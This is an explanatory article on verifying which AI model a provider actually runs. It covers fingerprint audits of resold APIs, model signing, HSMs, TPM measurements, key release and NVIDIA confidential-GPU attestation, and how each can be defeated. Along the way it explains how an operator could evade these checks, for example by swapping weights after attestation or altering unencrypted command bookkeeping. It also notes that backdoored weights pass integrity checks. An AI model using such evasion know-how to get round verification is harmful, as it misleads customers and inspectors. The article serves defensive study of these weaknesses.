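# Hardware for verifying AI models: what security modules can prove today, and the accelerator circuits proposed to check weights and computation

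## What does it mean to verify a model continuously?

An AI model, as a company runs it, is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The weights and the architecture (the fixed pattern of multiplications and additions that uses them) together determine what the model computes. The computation runs on accelerators, chips built for matrix arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most people who rely on a model see neither the weights nor the chips. They send text to a server, receive text back, and trust the operator's account of what happened in between.

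Verification replaces part of that trust with evidence. One party, the prover, makes a claim about its computation, and another, the verifier, checks it. The verifier might be a paying customer, a developer whose model runs in someone else's data centre, or an inspector checking compliance with an agreement about what a data centre may do. Continuous verification matters because a model can stay in service for weeks, while the usual checks cover a single moment, most often when the model is loaded.

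### What the answers alone reveal

The easiest evidence to collect is the text the model returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard case, in which a provider advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but secretly serves the version with 70 billion, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At two bytes per weight, the large model takes up about 810 gigabytes and the small one 140, so the provider has an obvious incentive to switch. The provider can also do this for only some of the requests.

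Something like this seems to happen in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 through undocumented routes. They tested 24 endpoints, each being one model at one reseller, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to a fixed set of questions with the answers of known models. At two of the resellers, requests for GPT-5 returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model behind the service but does not prove it, and that a service that passes during one measurement window may still switch models in the next.

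Subtler swaps are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, but accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. A statistical test on the whole distribution of answers did better for large models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, it detected the swap no more often than chance.

Newer audits do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, since honest providers also change sampling settings and system prompts, and counts the answers that still stand out. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged each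 of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was zero even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs a private copy of the weights, and the method counts some changes of numerical precision as legitimate. Another audit, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), distinguishes a swapped model well from a change of temperature, but it cannot isolate the effect of precision because its experiment never compared two precisions at the same provider.

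I would not dismiss these tests, but they all give a probability about a batch of text, so evidence about the numbers in memory has to come from the machine.

### The path of the weights

The weights start as files on a disk or in a network store. At startup, the server reads them into host memory, which is attached to its central processor (CPU). They then cross the PCIe bus, which links the CPU to the accelerator, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the accelerator die. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights as staying in HBM for as long as the service runs. The accelerator reads them on every forward pass, roughly once per word fragment that a language model writes, and never modifies them.

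The last part of the path is on the die. In a TPU, the HBM attaches to a core that contains a small vector memory and the matrix-multiply unit, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*. In a GPU, the last memories on the path are shared memory and registers, right next to the compute units. The software company Modular's handbook lists the register file of an Nvidia H100 as 256 kilobytes per multiprocessor (one of the chip's many processor cores). Only a very small part of a large model therefore fits at any time, and the rest has to be loaded again for the next pass.

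An attacker can change the weights at nearly every stage. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists compromised model repositories, tampering during loading, software bugs that let an intruder overwrite GPU memory, and malicious peripherals that write to it directly. Jain and colleagues add other customers' virtual machines, other GPUs on the same interconnect, and anyone who can attach a probe to the bus. Their concern is theft, and someone who can read weights cannot always change them, but their list shows how many parties can get close to the weights.

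The operator can also cheat without changing the model. They can leave the right weights in place and point the program at a different address, or send the request to a different machine.

### Four claims

A provider that says "you are getting the model you paid for" could be claiming any of the following.

1. The accelerator loaded the right weights.
2. Those weights are still unchanged.
3. Each output came from the declared computation on those weights.
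4. The machine ran nothing else.

The provider that advertises the 405-billion-weight model could load the right file at nine in the morning, produce sound evidence that it did, and then overwrite the memory with the small model at ten. Claim 1 would still be true, but it would be useless to anyone who sends a request after ten.

Now suppose nobody can alter the memory. The large model would stay intact all day, so Claim 2 would hold, but the provider could still cheat customers by routing their requests to a second server that holds the small model. It could also cheat without a second server by skipping some of the layers, doing the arithmetic at lower precision than it declared, or secretly adding an instruction to the prompt.

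Suppose next that every answer comes with proof of claim 3. The operator may still have used the accelerator's idle hours to train another model or to serve requests that appear in no log. This probably doesn't matter to customers, who got what they paid for, but it is the main concern of an inspector who must confirm that a cluster only answers queries.

If a proof of claim 3 for one answer is tied to a fingerprint of the right weights, claims 1 and 2 become unnecessary for that answer, which is why some designs check the arithmetic instead of the memory. Claim 4 differs from the others because it asserts the absence of undeclared work. No amount of evidence about declared work can exclude undeclared work unless it accounts for the machine's whole capacity or for everything that enters and leaves the machine.

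All four concern integrity, meaning which model runs and whether it runs as stated. A verified model may still behave badly. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the backdoored weights have a valid fingerprint and will pass every check. Integrity does ensure that a safety test applies to the model people go on to use. Zhang and colleagues show what can happen without it. Under one jailbreak attack, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on their harmfulness scale and the resold versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher who tested a reseller's endpoint would have understated the official model's risk.

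### Fingerprints, keys and the moment of checking

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight produces an unrelated hash, and finding different data with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A verifier who knows the hash of the right model can therefore compare 256 bits instead of the model's full 810 gigabytes.

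A hash alone does not identify who vouches for it, so the developer adds a digital signature using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signatures do not expire by themselves, so a provider could load last year's version of a model, properly signed, and pass the check.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that does a similar job, but the same secret key both makes and checks it. MACs are fast and work well for a chip protecting its own memory. They are a poor way to prove anything to an outside party, because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. An old block of data with its old tag will also pass the check unless the design tracks which version is current.

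According to Spoczynski and Melara, hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU takes several minutes, and hashing one that approaches a terabyte takes more than tens of minutes. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check part of a model later without hashing all of it again. To build one over four blocks of weights, A, B, C and D, one hashes each block, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and those of C and D together. Hashing these two results together gives a single value, the root, which is kept somewhere safe. Checking block C later requires only C itself, the fingerprint of D, the combined fingerprint of A and B, and the root. One hashes C, combines the result with the fingerprint of D, combines that with the fingerprint of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. If anyone has altered C, the outcome will differ. The saving grows with the size of the model. The 810-gigabyte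 model has about 200 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, and checking one of them takes 28 neighbouring fingerprints.

None of this helps if the data changes after the check. The interval between checking data and using it is the check-to-use gap (security engineers write TOCTOU, for "time of check, time of use"). Usually the CPU hashes the model and then copies it to the GPU, and anyone who can write to the bus or to GPU memory in the meantime can defeat the check. Spoczynski and Melara propose computing the hash on the GPU, where the weights will run. This removes the copy from the gap, but as far as I can tell it doesn't protect the hours that follow, because weights that matched at startup can still change later. They describe monitoring after the initial check as "typically absent or limited". One of their sample commands repeats the verification every 30 seconds, but an attacker who swaps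 weights in and out between two checks would go undetected. Closing the gap completely requires checking each block as the chip reads it, at the speed of the memory.

### What does the checking

Some component has to compute the hashes, and a compromised one can output any value its attacker chooses. Every scheme therefore depends on a root of trust, a component that the verifier assumes behaves correctly. It is usually a small circuit with fixed code and a key that the manufacturer installed. It hashes, or "measures", the first piece of software before that software starts. The first piece then measures the next, and so on.

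Attestation lets a remote verifier check these measurements. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the measurements, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the report contains the new random number so that an old report can't be reused, and compares the measurements with reference values. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more loosely, applying it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which no chip can provide in this way.

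An attestation covers only what the device measured. Even on a confidential GPU, a report on the software that the machine started doesn't cover the weights unless that software also hashed them. Cai and colleagues prefer trusted execution environments as a remedy, but they note that these require trust in the hardware maker instead of the provider, and that the verifier still needs measurements of both the weights and the software that runs them.

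Four kinds of hardware come up in this connection, and people often confuse them.

| Hardware | Where it sits | What it does | What its signature can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module (HSM) | A separate card or appliance | Keeps keys and uses them on request without releasing them | Whatever data someone submits, such as a model's hash |
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | A small chip in the computer | Records hashes of the software that the computer loads | That record |
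| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | An isolated area of a CPU, in some systems extended to a GPU | Runs code that the operating system and administrator cannot read or alter | The code and settings at launch, plus anything that code adds |
| On-chip root of trust | A block on the processor or accelerator die | Checks the chip's firmware at startup and holds its identity key | The chip's identity and firmware |

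They also work together. A TEE depends on an on-chip root of trust for its reports, and the developer's HSM may hold the key that signed the model. Running a workload inside TEEs is called confidential computing.

### Three adversaries

How much this proves depends on who is trying to cheat. The weakest attacker is a remote intruder, who has broken in over the network and may control all the ordinary software on the server but has no physical access to it. In this case the operator and the verifier want the same thing, so the operator can help with the checking.

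A cloud operator is harder to defend against because it runs the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), the storage and the network. Spoczynski and Melara treat all of these as untrusted. The operator's technicians can also reach the hardware during normal maintenance, though it would be strange for a cloud company to risk a laboratory attack on a customer's server.

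An owner with unlimited physical access can open the chip package, tap the bus, replace memory, try to extract the signing keys, and buy identical chips to practise on. The provider in the example has this access if it runs its own machines. If it rents them, it controls the software but has to get past the cloud operator to reach the hardware. RAND's page repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but this is the vendor's description, not a test result. Jain and colleagues point out that even under confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the weights are stored unencrypted in HBM, behind access controls that someone with a hardware probe may be able to bypass. Since the owner is also the prover, the verifier cannot count on anyone at the site to notice the probe.

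## What can a hardware security module or TPM prove about model weights?

Evidence about weights usually starts with the developer's signature. Developers often sign ordinary software file by file, but a model's files have to match. They include the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. If each file were signed separately, users could combine files that don't belong together and every signature would still be valid, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

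The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) puts one signature on the whole bundle. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released it in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The procedure has four steps.

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model. It can also split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
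2. It writes the file names and their hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and puts the result in a separate file, which travels with the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the manifest.

In a worked example, Red Hat signs a small IBM model, deletes its configuration file and checks the signature again. The check fails, although all the weights are still there.

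NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them, a copy of Llama 3.1, is 131 gigabytes. The signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha" that October.

According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a valid signature shows only that nobody tampered with the files between signing and verification. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so if an insider altered a model after training but before signing, the signature would cover the altered version. The Coalition therefore recommends first signing a model as early as possible and checking the signature as late as possible, just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. Even then, the signature can't rule out tampering between the check and the model's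 use.

The signature also covers only the files in the bundle. Spoczynski and Melara point to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without modifying the original files. A provider could add an undeclared adapter to a correctly signed model, and the signature would still be valid.

Developers can also sign other claims, such as a benchmark score or a list of training data. The signature proves who made the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the Coalition's remedy is for customers to trust that developer less.

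### What the HSM contributes

All of this depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign a malicious model in the developer's name. One defence is to avoid long-lived keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, and records each signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A developer who monitors the log can notice signatures they didn't make.

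The other defence is an HSM, which Sigstore's tool can use through PKCS #11, a standard interface for devices that hold keys. The tool hashes the files and builds the manifest on an ordinary computer. The HSM receives the manifest or its hash and returns a signature without releasing the key.

This makes the key hard to steal, but an intruder who controls the signing computer can still use it to sign a different model by submitting that model's hash. The HSM can't check whether a hash belongs to the model the developer meant to release, so it will sign the hash, and the signature will be as valid as any other.

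Automatic signing shifts this trust to the site that hosts the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model under the uploader's account during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. This is convenient for developers, but customers must then trust the site's login system and the site itself, which could sign something else under the same name.

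The size of model weights makes it hard to move more of the work from the signing computer to the HSM. Red Hat reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes. A 100-gigabyte model would then have five weight files, and their SHA-256 hashes would total 160 bytes. Makers rate HSMs in signatures per second because the inputs are this short. The slow part is hashing the 100 gigabytes on the CPU, though using the GPU might speed this up. Even if the HSM hashed all the weights, it would be hashing the copy that the host sent, and the host could still load a different copy into the accelerator.

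Running the model inside the HSM would avoid this problem, but it isn't realistic. An HSM needs memory for keys, and the shortest type of private key that Sigstore's tool accepts takes up 32 bytes. The model has 50 billion weights of two bytes each, so it takes up 100 GB, about three billion times as much. If it uses each weight once per word fragment, every fragment takes about 100 billion multiplications and additions, and an HSM has no matrix unit for this work. The HSM also cannot read the accelerator's HBM, so it cannot detect whether someone has overwritten the weights there.

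On its own, an HSM can prove facts only about its keys. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a service that gives customers cryptographic evidence that a certified HSM generated a key and still holds it. With this evidence, a verifier can consider it much less likely that someone has a copy of the signing key on a laptop.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

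Buyers often judge HSMs by their certificates under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test a particular version of a module, including how it manages keys, who may use it and how it resists physical attack. The certificate gives the module a security level from 1 to 4.

For physical protection, Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick. Level 3 adds circuits that erase unencrypted keys when someone opens the cover. Level 4 extends the protection over the module's whole surface and requires the module to withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to cause errors. Tamper-responsive enclosures like these could in principle also surround a larger machine.

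The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels. According to Encryption Consulting, it adds tests at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, which try to extract keys without opening the module, for example by measuring its power use. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* reports that makers must now also document where a module's random numbers come from. This matters for model signing because a predictable random number in an elliptic-curve signature can reveal the private key.

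NIST, the US standards agency, set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which new systems could use modules certified only under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, after which their certificates move to a Historical List. Jeremy Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, notes that the modules keep running, but that US federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. The change doesn't weaken signatures the modules have already made.

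Certification at any level doesn't cover the data that the module signs. A Level 4 HSM will sign the hash of a backdoored model, or of a file that isn't a model, if an authorised user submits it. The certificate covers only what is inside the module's casing, not the computer that calculated the hash or the accelerator that runs the model.

### How a TPM records what a computer loaded

A signature shows where a set of files came from, but a customer also needs to know which files a particular machine loaded. This is the job of a TPM. It contains a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR during normal operation. It can only extend the register:

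new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The TPM joins the measurement, itself a hash, to the old value before hashing the two together.

Suppose a register starts at zero. The firmware measures the boot program, B, and the register becomes hash(0, B). The boot program then measures the operating system, S, and the register becomes hash(hash(0, B), S). A verifier who knows the right B and S can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Malware that starts later can extend the register again, but it can't find a measurement that brings back the earlier value, because that would require reversing the hash. The boot registers reset only when the machine restarts, and then the measuring begins again.

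The TPM reports the registers by signing a quote, which contains their values and a fresh random number from the verifier, called a nonce. The verifier checks the quote against reference values, as with any other attestation.

Reference values can cover a great deal of software. In September 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced a service, built on a TPM called NitroTPM, that lets customers create a machine image together with its expected measurement and then check whether a running machine matches it (AWS, 2025). *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR 4 holds the hash of the boot program, which itself contains hashes of everything it may load next, so one register value can cover the whole image. PCR 12 covers the command line passed to the boot program, since the right program could behave differently with the wrong settings.

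According to the same documentation, AWS controls the earliest boot code, and the two registers that would normally record it, PCR 0 and PCR 1, always hold constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. The hypervisor, which AWS also runs, signs the report. The report is good evidence for a customer worried about remote intruders, but much weaker for one worried about AWS, because AWS supplies both the unrecorded code and the signature.

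To record the weights, the program that loads the model hashes the file and extends a TPM register with the result. The TPM cannot check that the hash belongs to the model that was loaded. If the program sends the hash of the large model but loads the small one, the register will match the large one. The verifier has to trust the loading program, on the grounds that an earlier register holds the program's hash and someone has inspected its code.

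Timing is the more serious problem. A provider could load the right file at nine and overwrite the memory at ten. If a customer sends a fresh nonce at eleven, the TPM will still return a valid quote with the right register values. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote after eleven, but the measurement in it dates from nine. The overwrite doesn't change the register values unless some program hashes the memory again and extends the register.

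So a quote can support claim 1, that the accelerator loaded the right weights, as long as the loading program sends the accelerator the same data it hashed. It doesn't support claim 2, because it doesn't track the memory after loading, or claim 3, because the registers contain nothing about individual requests and answers. It gives limited support for claim 4, because an image that blocks unlisted programs restricts what the machine can run. But a listed program can still process undeclared requests, and if the image includes training software, the machine can train another model.

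### AICert and the record of training

The same registers can record how a model was trained. AICert, a tool described in Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, uses them to bind a model's weights to the code and data of its training run.

The machine starts from a fixed image that outsiders can audit, and the TPM measures each layer of software as it loads. AICert then downloads the base model and the other inputs, hashes them and stores the hashes in PCR 14. After training, it hashes the finished weights and stores the result in PCR 8. Finally, it requests a quote over all the registers, signed with a key that the cloud provider verifies. Someone who later receives the weights can hash them, find the same hash in the record, and see which inputs and software are listed with it.

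The result is weaker than the "irrefutable proof of model provenance" Mithril Security calls it. AICert's library automatically checks the software registers against known values, but it has no reference values for the inputs and outputs, so users have to compare those hashes themselves. A user who skips this step has verified only the software. For some input files, the documented check compares SHA-1 hashes. Researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a dishonest trainer could in principle prepare clean and poisoned versions of a file with the same hash, train on the poisoned one and show auditors the clean one.

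The link between inputs and outputs is also indirect. The registers show that measured software hashed certain inputs and later hashed certain weights. To conclude that the weights resulted from training on those inputs, a verifier must also assume that the software did what its code prescribes and that nobody interfered with the machine's memory during the run. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could alter the weights before AICert hashed them, and the record would then contain a correct hash of the altered weights.

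The record includes a figure for the computing power used, taken from the training library's own count. Mithril Security argues that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the running time, which gives only an upper bound. That may be true for an honest user, but an inspector who wants to limit the size of training runs would still be relying on the training software to produce a correct count.

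Still, AICert establishes more than a signature alone, which a trainer can attach to a false claim about the data. To falsify AICert's record, the trainer has to compromise the measured software or the machine it runs on.

### Releasing the key only after a check

A developer can use these measurements to control access to secret weights. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key in an HSM or key service, which releases it only to a machine that passes attestation.

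According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the owner creates an exportable key in an HSM on Azure and attaches a release policy. A program inside a TEE gets a signed report on its environment from an attestation service and presents it to the key service. If the report matches the policy, the key service encrypts the key with a public key from the report. Only the environment with the matching private key can then read it, even if someone intercepts the reply on the network.

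The protection is only as specific as the policy. Microsoft's example requires a virtual machine that is protected by AMD's isolation technology and complies with Azure's rules. It doesn't name a program or a model, so any authorised caller on such a machine would receive the key, whatever software the machine was running. To restrict the key to particular software, the owner has to add the relevant measurements to the policy.

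Narrow policies are harder to maintain, however, because each software update changes the measurements. On AWS, a policy can check PCR 7, the register that records whose signatures the machine accepts on boot software, instead of the exact hash in PCR 4. The same policy then works across many updates, but it also allows old images with known flaws until the owner changes the signing certificate.

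An AWS teaching sample applies all this to a language model. It encrypts the weights and restricts decryption to machines with the right PCR 4 and PCR 7 values. The machine downloads the weights, obtains the key and decrypts them. It then extends PCR 15 with the model's hash and passes the weights to the program that runs the model. Because the hash enters the register only after decryption, the key service cannot use it to decide whether to release the key the first time. A customer can check the hash afterwards in a new report, subject to the timing limits described earlier.

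Anyone who can edit a key's policy can also undo the protection by adding a machine of their own. If the owner of an AWS key doesn't write a policy, AWS creates a default one that gives the owner's account full access, including decryption, without any attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a similar scheme for confidential GPUs, lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the scheme does not protect against.

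Key release mostly benefits the owner of the weights, who learns that the key went to an approved environment. The customer learns much less. Once the machine has the key, the key-release service can refuse later requests but can't take the key back. It also can't monitor what happens to the decrypted weights or which machine answers the customers.

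## What does attestation of a confidential GPU prove about a running model?

The evidence from an HSM or a TPM stops where data leaves the CPU. A confidential GPU extends that evidence to the GPU itself, because it has its own identity key, reports on its own firmware and can block the rest of the machine from accessing its memory. NVIDIA sold the first commercial version in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The later generations are Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

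The GPU needs a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) and holds the driver, the inference program and, at first, the weights. NVIDIA's scheme uses either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP for this. The virtual machine and the GPU form one protected area that the host operating system and the hypervisor are not supposed to be able to read.

NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and compared it with NVIDIA's patents.

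### From the fused key to the weight key

The chain of evidence runs as follows.

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU's fuses. According to NVIDIA, no software or firmware ever sees it. A certificate from NVIDIA vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, fixed code in read-only memory runs first, and the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore gives a different key.
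3. The driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU over the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The two sides agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, which protect the different kinds of traffic between them.
4. The GPU produces a report of 64 records and signs it with the attestation key. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
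5. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any have been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report.
6. The CPU supplies a second report, which covers the software that the virtual machine started with. NVIDIA's attestation service can check the two reports together.
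7. If both pass, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The CPU's report is essential because the GPU's report doesn't identify the software that uses the GPU. The virtual machine configures the GPU and handles all the sensitive data before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

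Nearly every step also depends on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and publishes the reference values. Another company can do the final comparison against those values. Cohere, which sells access to language models, uses an Intel service to check the evidence for its encrypted product, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. But any check of an NVIDIA GPU's report still relies on NVIDIA's certificates.

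### How the weights enter the evidence

None of this identifies the model. NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds the GPU's firmware, so they can't include the hash of a model that a customer loads later. If one B200 server held the advertised model with 405 billion weights and an identical server held the 70-billion version, their GPU reports would contain different chip identifiers but the same firmware hashes.

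The attestation evidence includes a hash of the weights only if software in the virtual machine computes and adds it. As with a TPM, the verifier has to trust that software, although the TEE isolates it better.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the private-inference company Tinfoil combines GPU and CPU attestation. A small program that runs first in the virtual machine enforces a configuration file that the launch measurement covers, collects reports from attached devices such as GPUs, and appends the results to the report that the CPU signs.

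A hash can fail to identify a model even if the hash function is sound. Gloria Z warns about schemes that don't specify how the values are arranged. For example, if a program hashes six weights as a plain sequence, a matrix with two rows of three gets the same hash as one with three rows of two. Another mistake is to hash the file before quantizing it, because the provider could then run an 8-bit copy while the evidence still contained the hash of the full 16-bit model. Settings outside the hash, such as environment variables and feature flags, also matter. A security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which Gloria Z cites, found that incomplete measurements were a source of vulnerabilities.

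### Protection while the model runs

A confidential GPU supports claim 2, that the weights stay unchanged, better than a TPM can, because it keeps the weights in a protected region of its memory and a firewall blocks the host from reaching that region over PCIe.

Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading all 4.2 million fields in the address range through which a host normally controls an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what most of those fields do. The test only read the fields, so it doesn't show whether a host could cause harm by writing to them.

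If the firewall holds, a provider that controls only the host can't load the right model and overwrite it later. But a provider that also wrote the software in the virtual machine could include a command that swaps the model, because that software has permission to write to the GPU's protected memory. The CPU would measure the software at launch, the verifier would accept it, and a later swap wouldn't change the measurement. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code, check that it contains no such command, and confirm that the measured hash matches that code.

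Claim 3, that each output came from the declared computation, works in much the same way. The customer's application can check the attestation, then encrypt the prompt so that only the attested environment can read it. Google Cloud provides software that does this for inference servers inside TEEs. The provider can't redirect the encrypted prompt to a cheaper server, because that server couldn't decrypt it. The attested program could still forward the decrypted prompt or skip layers if its code allowed this. Nothing in the chain checks the arithmetic, so the customer is trusting the audited code to run as written.

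The host also still has some influence over how the code runs. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave much of the bookkeeping data in plaintext. By changing that data, the host could reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the researchers think may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They didn't demonstrate an attack that changed a model's answer. They also couldn't assess the path that carries ordinary work from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, because the software for that path is closed-source.

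### What repeating the check would add

NVIDIA says the attestation handshake is "typically a one-time startup event" and so does not delay individual requests. A verifier could instead request attestation every hour.

Repeating attestation matters for a service that runs for weeks. A new report with a fresh nonce would prove that the same GPU can still sign and that its measured firmware and settings still match the reference values. It would reveal whether someone had replaced the card or restarted it with different firmware. It would also let the verifier account for certificates that NVIDIA has revoked, or firmware flaws that researchers have discovered, since the model started.

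The new report still wouldn't cover the weights. As with a TPM quote, if someone swapped the weights at ten o'clock, a report from eleven would show the same measurements as before unless the measured software had hashed the weights in HBM again.

Repeated attestation is more useful if it is tied to the session between the virtual machine and the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the protected memory before the GPU becomes visible to the rest of the system again. In principle, a regular signal tied to the original session keys could show that nobody had reset the GPU and given it to someone else in the meantime. The verifier would still have to trust the software in the virtual machine not to fake the signal.

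### Encryption on the bus, between GPUs and in memory

On Hopper, encryption protects the data that crosses PCIe, except for the exposed bookkeeping. The driver encrypts data inside the virtual machine and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues' test machine didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so their results don't cover NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

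Blackwell encrypts PCIe traffic in the same way. According to NVIDIA, its B200 and B300 servers also encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A large model needs this because its GPUs exchange intermediate results at almost every layer, and anyone who could alter these results could change the model's answer without changing its weights.

Sources disagree about whether the contents of GPU memory (HBM) are encrypted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU runs, and Jain and colleagues describe the weights on both Hopper and Blackwell as unencrypted. But Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads"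 on Hopper and Blackwell.

The evidence favors the view that data in HBM is unencrypted in both generations. Asad and Grunseid's list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, but not HBM. NVIDIA's phrase describes a CPU and a GPU working together, and may refer only to the CPU's memory, which TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt. Performance tests can't settle this, because a dedicated circuit could encrypt HBM without slowing it noticeably.

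NVIDIA supports attestation on Vera Rubin, but that doesn't show which connections the platform encrypts or whether it encrypts HBM. A verifier would need a specification from NVIDIA before assuming that Vera Rubin offers more protection than Blackwell.

The firewall keeps host software out whether or not HBM holds plaintext, so plaintext matters little against a remote intruder but a great deal against an owner with a probe. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks on the chip package.

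### TPUs, Trainium and AMD accelerators

There is less evidence for other accelerators. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple both mention enclaves for GPUs or TPUs in the designs of their private AI services. An attested session with a server may cover only the server's CPU, so a customer relying on attestation for a TPU should check that it includes a report on the TPU itself.

If an accelerator can't attest to itself, its operator can attach it to a TEE on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Hardware or the hypervisor can let only the TEE use the accelerator, or the operator can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight".

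For customers who use Amazon's Trainium chips, a NitroTPM report covers the software in their virtual machine but not the chip's firmware.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD CPUs, including ones that control NVIDIA GPUs. An SEV-SNP report therefore doesn't attest to an AMD Instinct accelerator. To match what an H100 offers, an Instinct chip would need a device key, a signed firmware report and published reference values, and a buyer should ask AMD for all three.

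### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slowed workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with the mode on and off, using the same disks, models and GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, poorly configured inference lost 30 to 40%, and eight-GPU training took about 10 to 13% longer.

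Most of the variation in inference slowdown comes from how the CPU sends work to the GPU. To run a model, the CPU submits many small programs, called kernels, to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The paper treats this difference as a minimum because each submission took about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in use.

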